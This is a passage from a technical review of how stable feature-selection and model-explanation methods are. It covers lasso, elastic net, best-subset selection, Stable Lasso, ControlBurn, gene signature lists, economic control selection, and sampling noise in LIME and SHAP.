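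Hanke and colleagues found that best-subset selection reliably performed best only when the predictors were uncorrelated and the noise was low. One of its worst settings had 1,000 observations of 100 predictors, with the ten relevant ones forming a block at ρ = 0.7 and noise with more than twice the variance of the signal. There it found at most five or six of the ten, even when allowed to select more predictors, and raising the solver's time limit from three minutes to an hour didn't help. An elastic net with a mostly ridge penalty selected exactly the right ten in all 100 runs. Its selection was therefore also stable across runs, although the study wasn't designed to measure stability.

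A rough calculation from this design suggests why. Once the other nine relevant predictors are in the model, the tenth has an effect of only about 1.4 standard errors. The largest chance effect among the 90 irrelevant predictors is usually above 2.5 standard errors, so best-subset selection fills its last places with some of these. But each relevant predictor on its own has a correlation of about 0.46 with the outcome, while the irrelevant ones have correlations near zero. A ridge-heavy penalty keeps correlated predictors together, which preserves this difference.

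Zhang, Bien and Taeb (2025), in *Quantifying uncertainty and stability among highly correlated predictors*, reported results more favorable to best-subset selection. Their 200 features included three clusters, each with one relevant feature and two noisy copies of it (a correlation of about 0.89). In three further blocks, an irrelevant feature was nearly the sum of several relevant ones. They repeated the experiment 500 times and compared the methods, each at the subset size where it predicted best. An approximate best-subset algorithm and the lasso predicted equally well, but the best-subset algorithm averaged 0.77 false positives to the lasso's 4.52 and had a stability of 0.88 to the lasso's 0.73.

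These numbers come from a measure that gives credit for near-copies. The similarity between two single features is their squared correlation, so replacing a feature with one of its copies in this design counts as about 80% agreement. The 0.88 therefore means that best-subset selection kept choosing features that carry much the same information, but not necessarily the same features.

The two studies also set different tasks. In Hanke and colleagues' hard case, a method must find every member of a group whose members all matter, and best-subset selection stops once the group is mostly represented. Zhang and colleagues ask for only one representative of each cluster, so stopping early is correct. In their study, the lasso selected more features than best-subset selection and was less stable, which shows that a sparser method need not be less stable. Neither result shows that best-subset selection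 is stable in general.

Part of the lasso's trouble is that analysts usually tune it for prediction, which lets in extra features. *What is in the model?* (2025) simulated correlations from 0 to 0.9 and found that the share of false discoveries never fell below about 30% for a lasso tuned by cross-validation, while stepwise selection got it as low as 3%. In small samples, however, stepwise selection mostly returned a model with no predictors, which is repeatable but useless. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), the lasso predicted more accurately than best-subset selection when the signal was weak, and less accurately when it was strong. The signal strength at which best-subset selection overtook the lasso typically rose with correlation.

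### The Stable Lasso

If the lasso is unstable because it treats near-copies alike, one remedy is to penalise them differently. Nouraie and colleagues first rank all the features by how useful they look, then give the feature with rank $r_j$ its own penalty weight:

$$\min_\beta\;\|y-X\beta\|^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j|\beta_j|,\qquad w_j=1-\frac{1}{r_j}$$

The penalty is zero for the top-ranked feature, half the usual amount for the second, 90% for the tenth, and almost the full amount for features far down the list. The ranking has to account for correlation between features, because an irrelevant feature can correlate strongly with the outcome just by being correlated with relevant ones. Nouraie and colleagues rank features with Air-HOLP, which orders them by the size of their coefficients in what is algebraically a ridge regression on all the features, with an automatically tuned penalty.

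Their main simulation is deliberately hard, with 100 observations of 1,000 features in five independent groups of 200. The correlations within the groups are 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99. Only one feature in each group is relevant, and its coefficient falls from 3 in the first group to 1 in the last. The irrepresentable condition holds, with a worst total of 0.99, so the lasso could find the right five features with enough data, but it has little chance with only 100 observations.

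For each of 100 simulated datasets, Nouraie and colleagues ran every method on 100 random halves of the data. The plain lasso had the lowest median stability of the methods in the main comparison, while the Stable Lasso's was 0.75. The Stable Lasso also had the best F1 score at every threshold for how often a feature had to be selected across the halves. It had higher stability and F1 scores than the sparse group lasso, even though that method was given the feature groups. A variant that penalises the joint selection of correlated features was about as accurate but less stable, and took over 72 hours on just 25 datasets. Transforming the features to remove their correlation gave slightly higher stability and slightly lower accuracy. The Stable Lasso remained the most accurate when the correlations were between 0.4 and 0.8.

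The stability figure is weak evidence that the method is stable, because Nouraie and colleagues computed the ranking once, from the full dataset, and used the same weights in all 100 halves. The score therefore leaves out any variation in the ranking itself. The worked example with ρ = 0.99 shows how large that variation can be. When the predictors' correlations with the outcome are (0.80, 0.79), ridge regression ranks predictor 1 first, and the weighted lasso with λ = 0.3 gives (0.80, 0). Swapping the two correlations but keeping the old weights gives (0.79, 0), which looks very stable. Recomputing the ranking after the swap puts predictor 2 first and gives (0, 0.80), the same complete switch that best-subset selection made.

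Nouraie and colleagues acknowledge that any fixed set of unequal weights tends to raise stability, even if the weights favour the wrong features. In their own results, for example, three different ranking methods gave almost the same stability. The most stable method in the main comparison, an adaptive lasso that takes its weights from a first lasso fit, had very poor accuracy. Its penalty factor for each feature is one divided by the sum of the feature's first-fit coefficient and one millionth, so a feature that the first fit dropped gets a penalty factor of a million. The later fits can do little except repeat the first one.

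The accuracy results are more convincing because they come from comparing each answer with the truth in 100 separate datasets. They suggest that the ranking helps the lasso find the relevant member of a group. Showing that it also makes the selection stable would require recomputing the ranking in each half, or comparing the features selected in independently drawn datasets.

The same caution applies to their real example, which uses 22,575 genes from 60 mice to predict the level of an enzyme. The plain lasso's stability never rose above 0.054, and the one gene it singled out appeared in 35% of the halves. The Stable Lasso reached 0.85 and selected two genes, in 100% and 88% of the halves. The second was the gene the plain lasso had found, and earlier studies had reported both. But a gene ranked first is not penalized, so it enters the model in every half regardless of the data. If the first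 gene held that rank, its 100% selection rate doesn't show how often it would be selected in a new sample of mice.

### Dilution

Dense scores avoid the choice between near-copies but suffer from dilution, the problem on which Liu and colleagues based their case for ControlBurn. A random forest scores a feature by how much its splits separate the classes, averaged over all the trees. When several features are near-copies, the trees split on each of them some of the time, which divides the score among them. Suppose a feature has a score of 0.30 and an unrelated, much weaker feature has 0.05. If the data also contain seven copies of the first feature, each of the eight versions gets about 0.0375, and the weak feature outranks them all.

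Liu and colleagues demonstrated it on the passenger list of the *Titanic*, where a random forest that predicted survival ranked age, sex and passenger class as the most important features. They then added simulated heights, weights, and thigh and shin bone lengths, generated from each passenger's age and sex. The scores of age and sex fell below those of height and weight, which added no new information, and passenger class overtook age. ControlBurn selected sex, passenger class and either age or one of its simulated stand-ins.

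The ControlBurn paper takes a chess dataset whose features have little correlation and adds 3, 5 or 7 copies of each of the three most important features, with a little random noise (a standard deviation of 0.1). On the original data, a forest trained on ControlBurn's features predicted about as well as one trained on the features with the highest importance scores. As the number of copies grew, the forest trained on ControlBurn's features predicted substantially better than the other. If a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, noise this small almost never pushes a value past the midpoint, so a tree can use a copy as well as the original, and the test is close to one with exact duplicates.

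Real datasets gave a much smaller effect. Liu and colleagues used AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, to compare the two ways of choosing features on 43 two-class benchmark datasets. They averaged the difference over lists of one to ten features. Most differences were within 0.01, which they attributed to the lack of correlated features in most of the datasets. The average favoured ControlBurn, and most of its largest gains came on datasets with correlated features. Some gains may instead come from forest importance favouring features with many possible split points, which is probably why the forest's top three features on census data included a population weight unrelated to income.

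Dilution is a different fault from instability. If eight copies each get about an eighth of the credit in every sample, their scores are stable but misleading when read one at a time. Summing a group's scores would restore its place in the ranking, if the analyst knows which features belong together. Liu and colleagues' experiments also test only forest importance, not SHAP or ridge regression, the two dense methods they name in their claim about stability.

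The experiments also don't measure ControlBurn's acknowledged instability. AUC can't reveal it, because a model that uses shin-bone length predicts almost as well as one that uses age. In the chess data with seven copies of each feature, if ControlBurn picked one of the eight versions of each feature at random, two runs would agree on all three only once in 512 times, and the average Jaccard index would be about 0.08. The actual index may be higher because the unaltered originals have a slight advantage, but the published experiments don't show whether it is.

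### How the design affects the result

Many of these simulations use groups whose members are interchangeable, which may make the lasso look worse than it is in practice. In the two-predictor calculation, more data made the lasso's choice consistent only when one predictor had a real advantage. Real features in a group usually differ in how well they measure the relevant quantity, though an analyst seldom knows by how much.

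The choice of which features are relevant can favour one method over another. The elastic net tends to give members of a group similar weights, which matches the truth when they all have the same positive effect. Hanke and colleagues note that they used only effects of equal size and sign, although they see no reason why other effects would help best-subset selection in particular. *Comparing Bayesian Variable Selection to Lasso Approaches for Applications in Psychology* varied the arrangement of the relevant features, and the table gives its results for 100 observations and ρ = 0.8. In the mixed arrangement the true effects are spread among the irrelevant predictors, and in the clustered one they are grouped together.

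| Arrangement | Lasso: irrelevant predictors included | Lasso: small true effects included | Elastic net: irrelevant predictors included | Elastic net: small true effects included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed | 34.2% | 77.5% | 37.2% | 77.4% |
| Clustered | 14.9% | 88.8% | 16.3% | 91.6% |

In *Comparing Bayesian Variable Selection to Lasso Approaches for Applications in Psychology*, the arrangement mattered far more than the choice between the two methods. The same lasso at the same correlation could have a false-inclusion rate of 15% or 34%, depending on the arrangement.

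The elastic net's advantage also shrinks when only some members of a group are relevant. *Stability Selection via Variable Decorrelation* (2025) simulated groups with one relevant member each. Removing the correlation between features made the elastic net's selections significantly more stable, so the ridge penalty alone had left considerable instability. In *Bayesian Stability Selection and Inference on Selection Probabilities* (2024), correlated predictors still split the selections among themselves under an elastic net.

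Except for the forest experiments, all of these designs also simulate a linear relationship and then fit a linear model, which removes a source of error found in real data. *Investigating the instability of variable selection in Lasso-penalized Cox proportional hazards models* (Dobies and Huscher, 2026) used clinical records of people aged 70 and over, with 20 candidate predictors. When only the random cross-validation split used to choose λ changed, the lasso kept between 13 and 20 predictors of death, and between 3 and 16 predictors of a combined outcome of death and cardiovascular events. The elastic net was no clear improvement, and its model size varied most when the penalty was 40% lasso and 60% ridge. The study focused more on how many predictors each model kept than on which ones. *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability* (2011) compared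 32 selection methods on gene data and also found that the elastic net was not significantly more stable than the lasso.

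## Resampled real data: genes, house prices and economic regressions

The rule that generated the outcome in a real dataset is unknown, so researchers can't count how many of a method's chosen features are wrong. They can still measure how much the choice depends on the particular examples in the data by running the method on random subsets of one dataset and comparing the sets of features it selects, although this comparison can't show which set is right.

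The result also depends on how many examples the subsets share. In *The influence of feature selection methods on accuracy, stability and interpretability*, Haury, Gestraud and Vert compared pairs of subsets that shared 80% of their patients with pairs that shared none. Only the pairs with no shared patients gave results like those from separate groups of patients. Averaging over bootstrap samples seemed to help one method when the subsets overlapped, but not when they didn't. Overlapping subsets contain much of the same noise, which makes a method look more repeatable than it is.

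### Breast-cancer gene lists

Many research groups have looked for short lists of genes whose activity in a tumour predicts whether breast cancer will return, but their lists share very few genes. This could be because the groups studied different patients with different equipment. Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, removed both differences by analysing a single dataset with a single method. The list still depended strongly on which patients they used to choose the genes, and the same analysis could have produced many lists that predict equally well.

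In a conference abstract with the same title, Kela, Ein-Dor and Getz (2005) give three reasons. Many genes correlate with survival, the correlations differ little in strength, and they fluctuate strongly from one subset of patients to another. As a rough calculation, suppose two genes, uncorrelated with each other, have true correlations of 0.30 and 0.28 with survival. With 100 patients, the sampling error in the difference is about 0.13, more than six times the true difference of 0.02, so the weaker gene ranks higher in about 44% of samples. With 1,000 patients it still ranks higher in about 32%. Selection can therefore be unstable even between uncorrelated features if they are about equally useful.

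Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006) estimated that breast-cancer studies would typically need several thousand patients for two gene lists to share half of their genes. Kim (2009), in *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy*, gives their figures as 2,000 to 3,000 patients for a 50% overlap and 500 to 800 for 20%.

Kim tested the estimate by pooling eight datasets from the same type of microarray, a chip that measures the activity of thousands of genes at once. He drew 200 random samples of each size from the 1,372 patients and listed the 100 genes most strongly linked to survival in each. Lists from 100 patients shared 1.33% of their genes on average, hardly more than random lists would. Lists from 600 patients shared 16.56%, which is about 0.16 on the chance-corrected measure of Nogueira and colleagues, a value that counts as poor.

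Even 16.56% is probably too high for independent studies, because two random samples of 600 from 1,372 patients have about 262 patients in common. Kim's method also scores every gene separately and keeps the top 100, rather than using sparse regression.

The predictions were much more repeatable than the lists. Kim set aside 100 patients, trained classifiers on different samples of the others, and counted how often two classifiers gave a patient the same prognosis. They agreed 83.3% of the time with 100 training patients and 94.61% with 300. These classifiers used every gene that passed a significance test instead of a fixed list of 100, so the results for predictions and lists are not strictly comparable. The classifiers also agreed with each other far more often than they predicted patients' outcomes correctly. The lowest average error rate in Kim's tests was 34.66%, compared with 50% for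 guessing.

### Whether a better selection method helps

Haury, Gestraud and Vert tested eight basic selection methods on four groups of 125 to 286 breast-cancer patients, with data on 12,065 genes. They ran each method in four versions, one that ran it once and three that combined results from 50 bootstrap samples. Every version chose 100 genes, on which they then trained simple classifiers.

The choice of genes hardly affected accuracy. With the classifier that worked best overall, the AUC was 0.63 for genes chosen by the lasso or the elastic net, 0.66 for genes chosen by a t-test on each gene separately, and 0.62 for 100 random genes. The preprint reported that the t-test was significantly better than random choice. The published version used a different statistical test and reported that no method was significantly better than random choice.

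The t-test also gave the most stable lists of any method that predicted reasonably well. Haury and colleagues were not surprised that the lasso was unstable, because it avoids redundant genes and many genes have related functions. They had expected more of the elastic net, but it did not significantly improve on the lasso. This may be partly because they fixed the ridge penalty in proportion to the lasso penalty, and so never tried the ridge-heavy mixture that worked well in the simulation by Nogueira and colleagues.

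The limit of 100 genes may also matter, because it can split a group of correlated genes. *Meta-analysis of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* identifies 524 genes significantly linked to survival, of which 71%, or about 370, rise and fall with the genes for cell proliferation. An elastic net limited to 100 genes could not keep this whole group. If every list were a random 100 of those 370 genes, two lists would share about 27, whereas Kim's lists from 600 patients shared about 17.

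Two of the other methods, relative entropy and the Bhattacharyya distance, show why stability alone is a poor goal. Both measure how far apart a gene's values lie in two groups of patients, and both produced gene lists that were more stable than random ones but predicted worse. Haury and colleagues traced this to genes with low activity and a few extreme values. These genes' scores barely depended on which patients relapsed, so the methods kept choosing them for a reason unrelated to the disease.

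Random gene lists are often surprisingly good predictors of breast cancer survival. *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome* compares 47 published lists with 1,000 random lists of the same size. Only 18 of the 47 had a stronger link to survival than 95% of the random lists, and 11 had a weaker link than the median random list. When so many genes carry some information about survival, a list can predict well without containing any particular gene.

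Some researchers respond that the lists can reflect the same biology even when they contain different genes. In *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer*, two well-known lists share only two genes but 142 functional groups of genes. This overlap is weaker evidence than it seems, because if hundreds of genes vary with cell proliferation, almost any predictive list will include some of them. Haury and colleagues also compared the biological processes most strongly represented in each list and found them about as unstable as the genes. Among methods run only once, only those that score each gene separately produced lists whose processes were significantly more stable than those of random lists.

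They attributed most of the instability to small samples. Lists from separate halves of one patient group disagreed about as much as lists from different groups, so differences between hospitals or laboratories can't be the main cause. They found signs that such differences begin to matter in larger samples.

The more recent *Revisiting AI Interpretability in Precision Oncology* examines how consistently different methods rank features in the breast-cancer data of the Cancer Genome Atlas, a large public collection of DNA, RNA and protein measurements. Two simple methods, Spearman's rank correlation and highly variable gene selection, were notably consistent across repeated analyses. Spearman's correlation scores each feature separately against survival, much as the t-test does. Highly variable gene selection, which was perfectly consistent, ranks genes by how much their activity varies between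 patients. It doesn't use survival data, so its consistency isn't evidence that the top genes predict survival.

### House prices

A shortage of data can't explain the instability in the housing example. In *Machine Learning* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*, 2017), Mullainathan and Spiess used 150 variables to predict the logarithm of home value for 51,808 owner-occupied homes from the 2011 American Housing Survey. They split the homes at random into ten groups of about 5,000 and fitted the lasso to each. Each group had more than 30 homes per variable, whereas Haury and colleagues had more than 40 genes per patient.

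Each of the ten fits left out more than half of the variables, but a variable used in one fit was often missing from another, and Mullainathan and Spiess saw few stable patterns overall. They chart the selections but give no overlap score, so the instability is hard to compare with that of the gene lists. The model's R², the share of price variation it explained, stayed roughly constant from group to group.

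They used the same λ for all ten fits, which rules out tuning as the cause, and they report similar results when λ is tuned separately in each group. In the clinical records that Dobies and Huscher used, however, tuning alone greatly changed the number of predictors.

Mullainathan and Spiess attribute the instability to correlation between features. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house are substitutes for predicting its price, so the lasso can use either. They also add some redundancy deliberately. They generally include coarser versions of variables alongside the detailed ones, because a penalised model can predict better if it doesn't have to construct the coarse versions itself.

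They warn against reading meaning into what the lasso leaves out. Their main model, fitted to 10,000 homes, didn't use the number of dining rooms, but this doesn't show that dining rooms have no bearing on price once the other variables are known. In an ordinary regression, two closely correlated variables would both have large standard errors, and a reader would see that the data can't separate their effects. The lasso reports one variable and omits the other without showing this uncertainty.

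The main model, a lasso, explained 43.3% of the variation in held-out homes, compared with 41.7% for least squares with all the variables and 45.5% for a random forest. Dropping variables therefore did not reduce accuracy, but the lasso's accuracy is not evidence for the particular variables it kept.

The instability also led Mullainathan and Spiess to doubt that the irrepresentable condition, under which the lasso finds the right features in large samples, is realistic for these data. They may well be right, but the instability doesn't prove it. Even if the condition held, variables with weak effects would be selected in some groups of 5,000 homes and not in others, because their coefficients would lie close to the point where the lasso sets them to zero.

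### Economic regressions

Economists often use the lasso to choose control variables. To estimate how access to abortion affected later crime, for example, they regress crime rates on abortion rates and controls such as income, unemployment and police numbers. When there are hundreds of possible controls, many follow a procedure that Belloni, Chernozhukov and Hansen proposed in 2014. One lasso predicts the outcome from the controls and another predicts the treatment, here the abortion rate. The economist keeps every control that either lasso selects and estimates the effect by least squares, where only the coefficient on the treatment is of interest.

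Kolesár, Müller and Roelsgaard (2026), in *The Fragility of Sparsity*, tested this number against a change that none of the resampling studies cover. They kept the data and the method and changed only how they coded the controls. Regressions usually represent a categorical variable, such as region, by a column of zeros and ones for each category except a baseline. Least squares estimates the same treatment effect whichever category is the baseline, but the lasso may not.

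Suppose crime is the same in 19 of 20 regions and 5 points higher in the other. If the baseline is one of the 19 ordinary regions, a single coefficient of 5 describes the differences. If the baseline is the high-crime region, each of the other 19 has a coefficient of −5. The predictions are identical, but the sum of absolute coefficients is 5 in the first case and 95 in the second, so the lasso penalty is 19 times as large in the second.

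Kolesár and colleagues applied such changes to three published studies. The crime study by Belloni and colleagues has 303 columns of controls, nine of which are redundant, and there are about 3 trillion ways to choose which nine to drop. Changing that choice amounts to reordering the columns. Ferrara (2022) examined whether the deaths of semi-skilled white soldiers in the Second World War opened semi-skilled jobs to Black workers in the American South, and selected controls by t-tests. Enke (2020) related voters' moral values to their support for Donald Trump. The table gives estimated effects with standard errors in brackets. The last column shows how far the estimate moved when Kolesár and colleagues changed only which redundant columns or baseline categories they dropped.

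| Outcome | Least squares | Published method | Range after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 0.006 (0.755) | −0.160 (0.112) | −0.216 to −0.109 |
| Property crime | −0.154 (0.223) | −0.110 (0.045) | −0.137 to −0.054 |
| Semi-skilled Black workers | 0.118 (0.126) | 0.548 (0.167) | 0.242 to 0.657 |
| Trump vote in 2016 | −12.399 (1.357) | −12.335 (1.050) | −12.357 to −11.955 |

The effect on property crime is statistically significant with the original coding, but at the weak end of the range it is −0.054 with a standard error of 0.047, which is not significant. The estimate for Black workers moved by more than three standard errors. The voting estimates moved least, by a third to a half of a standard error. When Kolesár and colleagues also varied the value around which they centred variables before squaring or multiplying them, the estimated effects on violent crime and murder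 changed sign.

### How rare sparse descriptions are

Kolesár and colleagues prove three theorems that explain why recoding matters so much. In their examples, they start from an outcome that depends on one control, rewrite the controls at random, and ask whether a small number of the new controls still describes the outcome well. "Small" means well below $\sqrt p/\log p$ for $p$ controls. This condition concerns growth rates and sets no exact limit, but it is strict. For the 294 independent controls in the crime study, $\sqrt p/\log p$ is only about 3.

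The most drastic rewriting is a random rotation, which replaces every control with a random mixture of all of them. With $p$ controls, the probability that a sparse description still exists is roughly $p^{-p/4}$, or less than $10^{-21}$ for 50 controls. This result is a benchmark, since researchers don't rotate controls at random. The other theorems cover choices closer to real practice. If an analyst represents a categorical variable by random groupings of its categories, the probability of a sparse description falls exponentially as the number of categories grows. If the analyst uses powers of a variable and picks the centring point at random, the probability also falls towards zero, but very slowly.

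The choice of baseline category does little harm if nearly all categories have the same effect. In the example with 20 regions, 19 of the 20 possible baselines give a sparse description. But if crime depends on whether people are young or old, and the data have a column for each year of age, no choice of baseline year gives a sparse description. A single column that marks everyone above a certain age does. An economist who relies on the lasso therefore has to argue that few controls matter under the chosen coding. Among the highly cited papers that Kolesár and colleagues surveyed, 76% didn't make clear what the coding was.

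### The comparison with least squares

Kolesár and colleagues recommend plain least squares unless there are nearly as many controls as examples, or more. They show that if the errors all have the same variance and some further conditions hold, a sparse method's squared standard error is at least $1-p/n$ times that of least squares, for $p$ controls and $n$ examples. With one control for every five examples, a sparse method therefore reduces the standard error by at most 11%. Of the papers they surveyed, 62% had fewer controls per example than that, and only one had more controls than examples.

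By the same formula, sparsity should reduce the standard error in the crime study by at most about 30%, since the study has 294 controls and 576 examples. The published reduction for violent crime is 85%. Unless the error variances are very unequal, a reduction that large suggests that the lasso dropped controls that matter.

Least squares is a dense method, but this result doesn't favour dense methods in general, because ridge regression is also dense and depends on the coding. In the example with 20 regions, the ridge penalty rises from 25 to 475 when the high-crime region becomes the baseline. Least squares doesn't depend on the coding, but its coefficients moved the most in the two-predictor example when the data changed slightly. In the crime study, its standard error for violent crime is nearly seven times that of the lasso-based method, so its estimate is too imprecise to be of much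 use.

Many economists report a lasso-based estimate next to a least-squares one to check the latter. Kolesár and colleagues argue that the comparison should instead be used to check the assumption of sparsity. If the controls are sparse, the two estimates should differ by no more than the extra noise in least squares allows, and the lasso should fit the data nearly as well as least squares does. A large difference in the estimates or the fit is evidence against sparsity. They built a statistical test from each idea and applied both to the seven outcomes in the three studies. With the original coding, at least one test rejected sparsity for six outcomes. For five of those six, at least one test rejected it in the regression that predicts the treatment from the controls. For five of the seven outcomes, at least one test rejected sparsity under every coding they tried.

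### Whether the truth is sparse

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2021) asked more directly whether economic data are sparse. Their Bayesian model estimates from the data how many predictors to include and how strongly to shrink their coefficients, without assuming that few predictors matter. It usually spread its probability over a wide range of models, often with many predictors, rather than concentrating it on one sparse model. Kolesár and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sparsity may not be a compelling assumption for data that economists commonly use.

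In a single dataset, such a spread may mean that the outcome depends on many predictors, or that it depends on a few that can't be distinguished from their near-copies. In the two-predictor example with ρ = 0.99, a Bayesian analysis of 100 examples would also leave it uncertain which predictor to include, even if only one mattered.

For house prices and breast cancer, different sets of features predict about equally well, and held-out data can confirm this. But no held-out sample contains the true effect of abortion on crime, so when two codings give different estimates, an economist can't use predictive accuracy to tell which to believe.

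How much a larger dataset would help depends on how many genes are informative about survival. If a few clearly stood out, the lists would eventually agree as more patients were added. The breast-cancer results suggest that several hundred genes carry similar information about survival. In that case, the choice of 100 genes would remain partly arbitrary even in a study with thousands of patients.

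## Repeated explanations of one fixed model

Anyone explaining a trained model can query it as often as time allows, whereas a cancer study can't easily recruit thousands more patients. LIME and the sampling versions of SHAP estimate their scores from random queries, and for a fixed model and input these estimates approach definite values as the number of queries increases. Repeated runs therefore show how much of an explanation's instability comes from using too few queries and how much would remain with almost any number of them.

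### LIME from run to run

Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest of 500 trees to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. They then used LIME with the lasso option to explain its prediction for one tumour. Each explanation listed five features and was based on 1,000 synthetic points. Only three features appeared in all 100 runs.

They also ran LIME 20 times and calculated the average Jaccard index over all pairs of runs for the top one, two, three, four and five features. They did the same for a recurrent neural network (a model for sequences) that predicts sepsis from 25 variables over 24 hours, or 600 inputs. The table compares LIME with S-LIME, their modified version, which keeps adding synthetic points until a statistical test passes or the number of points reaches a cap.

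| Features compared | Tumour: LIME | Tumour: S-LIME | Sepsis patient 1: LIME | Sepsis patient 1: S-LIME | Sepsis patient 2: LIME | Sepsis patient 2: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1 | 0.61 | 1.0 | 0.37 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| Top 2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.29 | 1.0 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| Top 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.19 | 1.0 |
| Top 4 | 0.66 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.96 |
| Top 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.0 | 0.18 | 0.78 |

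For the tumour, the same two features always ranked highest, but their order varied between runs. An index of 0.61 is consistent with one order in 15 runs and the other in 5. Two sets of four that differ in one feature already score 0.6, so the average of 0.66 for the top four means that two runs agreed on the fourth feature only about 15% of the time. For the second sepsis patient, two runs typically shared one or two of their five features.

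S-LIME has a similar problem despite its 0.85. Either of two features with nearly equal effects could rank fifth, and only about 55% of pairs of runs ranked the same one fifth, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

The comparison mostly shows the effect of using more points. LIME used 1,000, a fifth of its software's default, while S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for the forest and 100,000 for the network. In three of the table's five rows, the explanations for the chosen tumour were also less stable than those for most tumours. LIME's average index over 50 tumours fell from 0.90 for the top feature to 0.80 for the top five. Over 50 sepsis patients, it fell from 0.54 to 0.34.

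Zhou and colleagues suggest that the network's complexity and its 600 inputs explain the low scores. Correlation may also contribute. The researchers filled each missing reading with the patient's most recent one, so successive hours often held identical values, which gave the network little basis for weighting one hour more than the next. If it gives several hours similar weight, LIME has to select among inputs of nearly equal importance.

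The type of model also matters. With a support vector machine trained on the tumour data, LIME always put the same feature first, but the index fell to 0.35 for the top two and 0.18 for the top five. Even with up to 100,000 points, S-LIME reached only 0.67 for the top five.

### How many points settle an order

With the lasso option, LIME adds features one at a time. At each step it picks the feature most correlated with the residual, the part of the model's output that the explanation doesn't yet account for. Let $r_t$ be the residual at synthetic point $t$, and let features 1 and 2 be the two leading candidates. LIME compares two averages over $n$ points,

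$$\hat c_1=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n r_t\,x_{t1},\qquad \hat c_2=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n r_t\,x_{t2}$$

and adds the feature with the larger one. (A feature with a negative correlation changes sign first.) The difference $\hat\Delta=\hat c_1-\hat c_2$ is itself an average of $n$ terms, so by the central limit theorem it is roughly normal with variance $\sigma^2/n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of $r_t(x_{t1}-x_{t2})$.

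A second run with fresh points gives its own difference, with the same variance. The two differences therefore deviate from each other with variance $2\sigma^2/n$. For the second run to pick the same feature with probability of about 1 − α, Zhou and colleagues require

$$\hat\Delta>Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n>\frac{2\sigma^2Z_\alpha^2}{\hat\Delta^2}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. S-LIME applies this test whenever a feature is about to enter. If the test fails with a p-value of $p_n$, S-LIME increases the number of points to $n(Z_\alpha/Z_{p_n})^2$ and starts again. With α = 0.05, a p-value of 0.20 at 1,000 points calls for about 3,800 points, and a p-value of 0.45 for about 170,000.

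The gap is squared in the denominator, so a gap ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many points. Zhou and colleagues' simplest example has three normally distributed features and the rule $y=x_1+0.75x_2+0.7x_3$. Although the features were independent and the data had no noise, the lasso added feature 3 before feature 2 in about 20% of runs with 1,000 points.

Their formula accounts for this. When the second feature is about to enter, the gap is 0.05 and σ is about 1.8, so the difference has a standard deviation of 0.057 and the order should reverse in about 19% of runs. The table extends the calculation to smaller gaps, with α = 0.05.

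| Coefficient of feature 3 | Gap from feature 2 | Points needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.05 | about 7,000 |
| 0.74 | 0.01 | about 180,000 |
| 0.749 | 0.001 | about 18 million |
| 0.75 | 0 | no number is enough |

A near-tie makes the list of top features unstable only when the list ends between the tied features. Zhou and colleagues also explained a known formula at a point where one input has the largest effect, two have similar, smaller effects, and two more have local weights of 5.2 and 5. LIME's index was 1.0 for the top one, three and five features, but 0.82 for the top two and 0.79 for the top four, where the cutoff split a pair. S-LIME ordered each pair consistently and scored 1.0 for all five list lengths.

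S-LIME can do more computation than a reader needs, because it tests the order in which features enter even when all of them would be selected anyway. At each step it compares only the two leading candidates. Zhou and colleagues did not correct for the other candidates because they saw no loss from leaving the correction out. The same test works for other methods that add one feature at a time, including the forward selection that LIME's software uses by default for short explanations.

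### What extra points don't fix

As LIME samples more points, its output approaches a single explanation, but that explanation depends on how far from the input the points lie. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2019) separates three sources of uncertainty in LIME: the random draw of points, the settings for their number and spread, and differences between inputs in how believable the explanations are.

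To test the effect of the spread of the points LIME samples, they used a decision tree to divide simulated data with eight features into six regions. In each region, the label depended on only three features. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region. In several regions, LIME mostly picked the features that the tree used to divide the data and missed those that mattered locally. When they cut the spread to a tenth of the default in one of these regions, LIME found the three correct features. Sampling more points at the default spread would have made LIME return the wrong features more consistently.

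In the paper's text example, a classifier separated posts about electronics from posts about cryptography with 92% accuracy. For one post, LIME chose the same three relevant words in every run. For another, it chose words with no clear connection to either topic, so a reader who saw only the first post's explanation would trust the classifier more than one who saw only the second's.

LIME can also be stable. Zhang and colleagues trained a random forest to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 50 runs on each of two defendants, LIME consistently chose the same five features, which included race and age.

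### SHAP estimates change too

SHAP is less stable than its reputation suggests when software estimates the scores from a random sample of feature subsets. In *Shaping Up SHAP*, Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues (2024) ran Kernel SHAP 20 times on one input from a dataset of dry beans, with 200 subsets per run, and measured a Jaccard index of 0.74. They traced the instability to how the software picks subsets.

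Kernel SHAP gives the most weight to subsets that contain very few features or nearly all of them. Kelodjou and colleagues group the subsets into layers, where layer $i$ holds those with exactly $i$ features present or exactly $i$ absent. With 15 features, the first three layers have 30, 210 and 910 subsets. Given a budget of 1,200, Kernel SHAP takes all of layers 1 and 2 and then draws the other 960 subsets at random from the remaining layers, which hold more than 32,000. Their version, ST-SHAP, also takes all of layer 3 and draws only the last 50 at random, from layer 4. With a budget of 1,150 it draws nothing at random, so every run gives the same scores.

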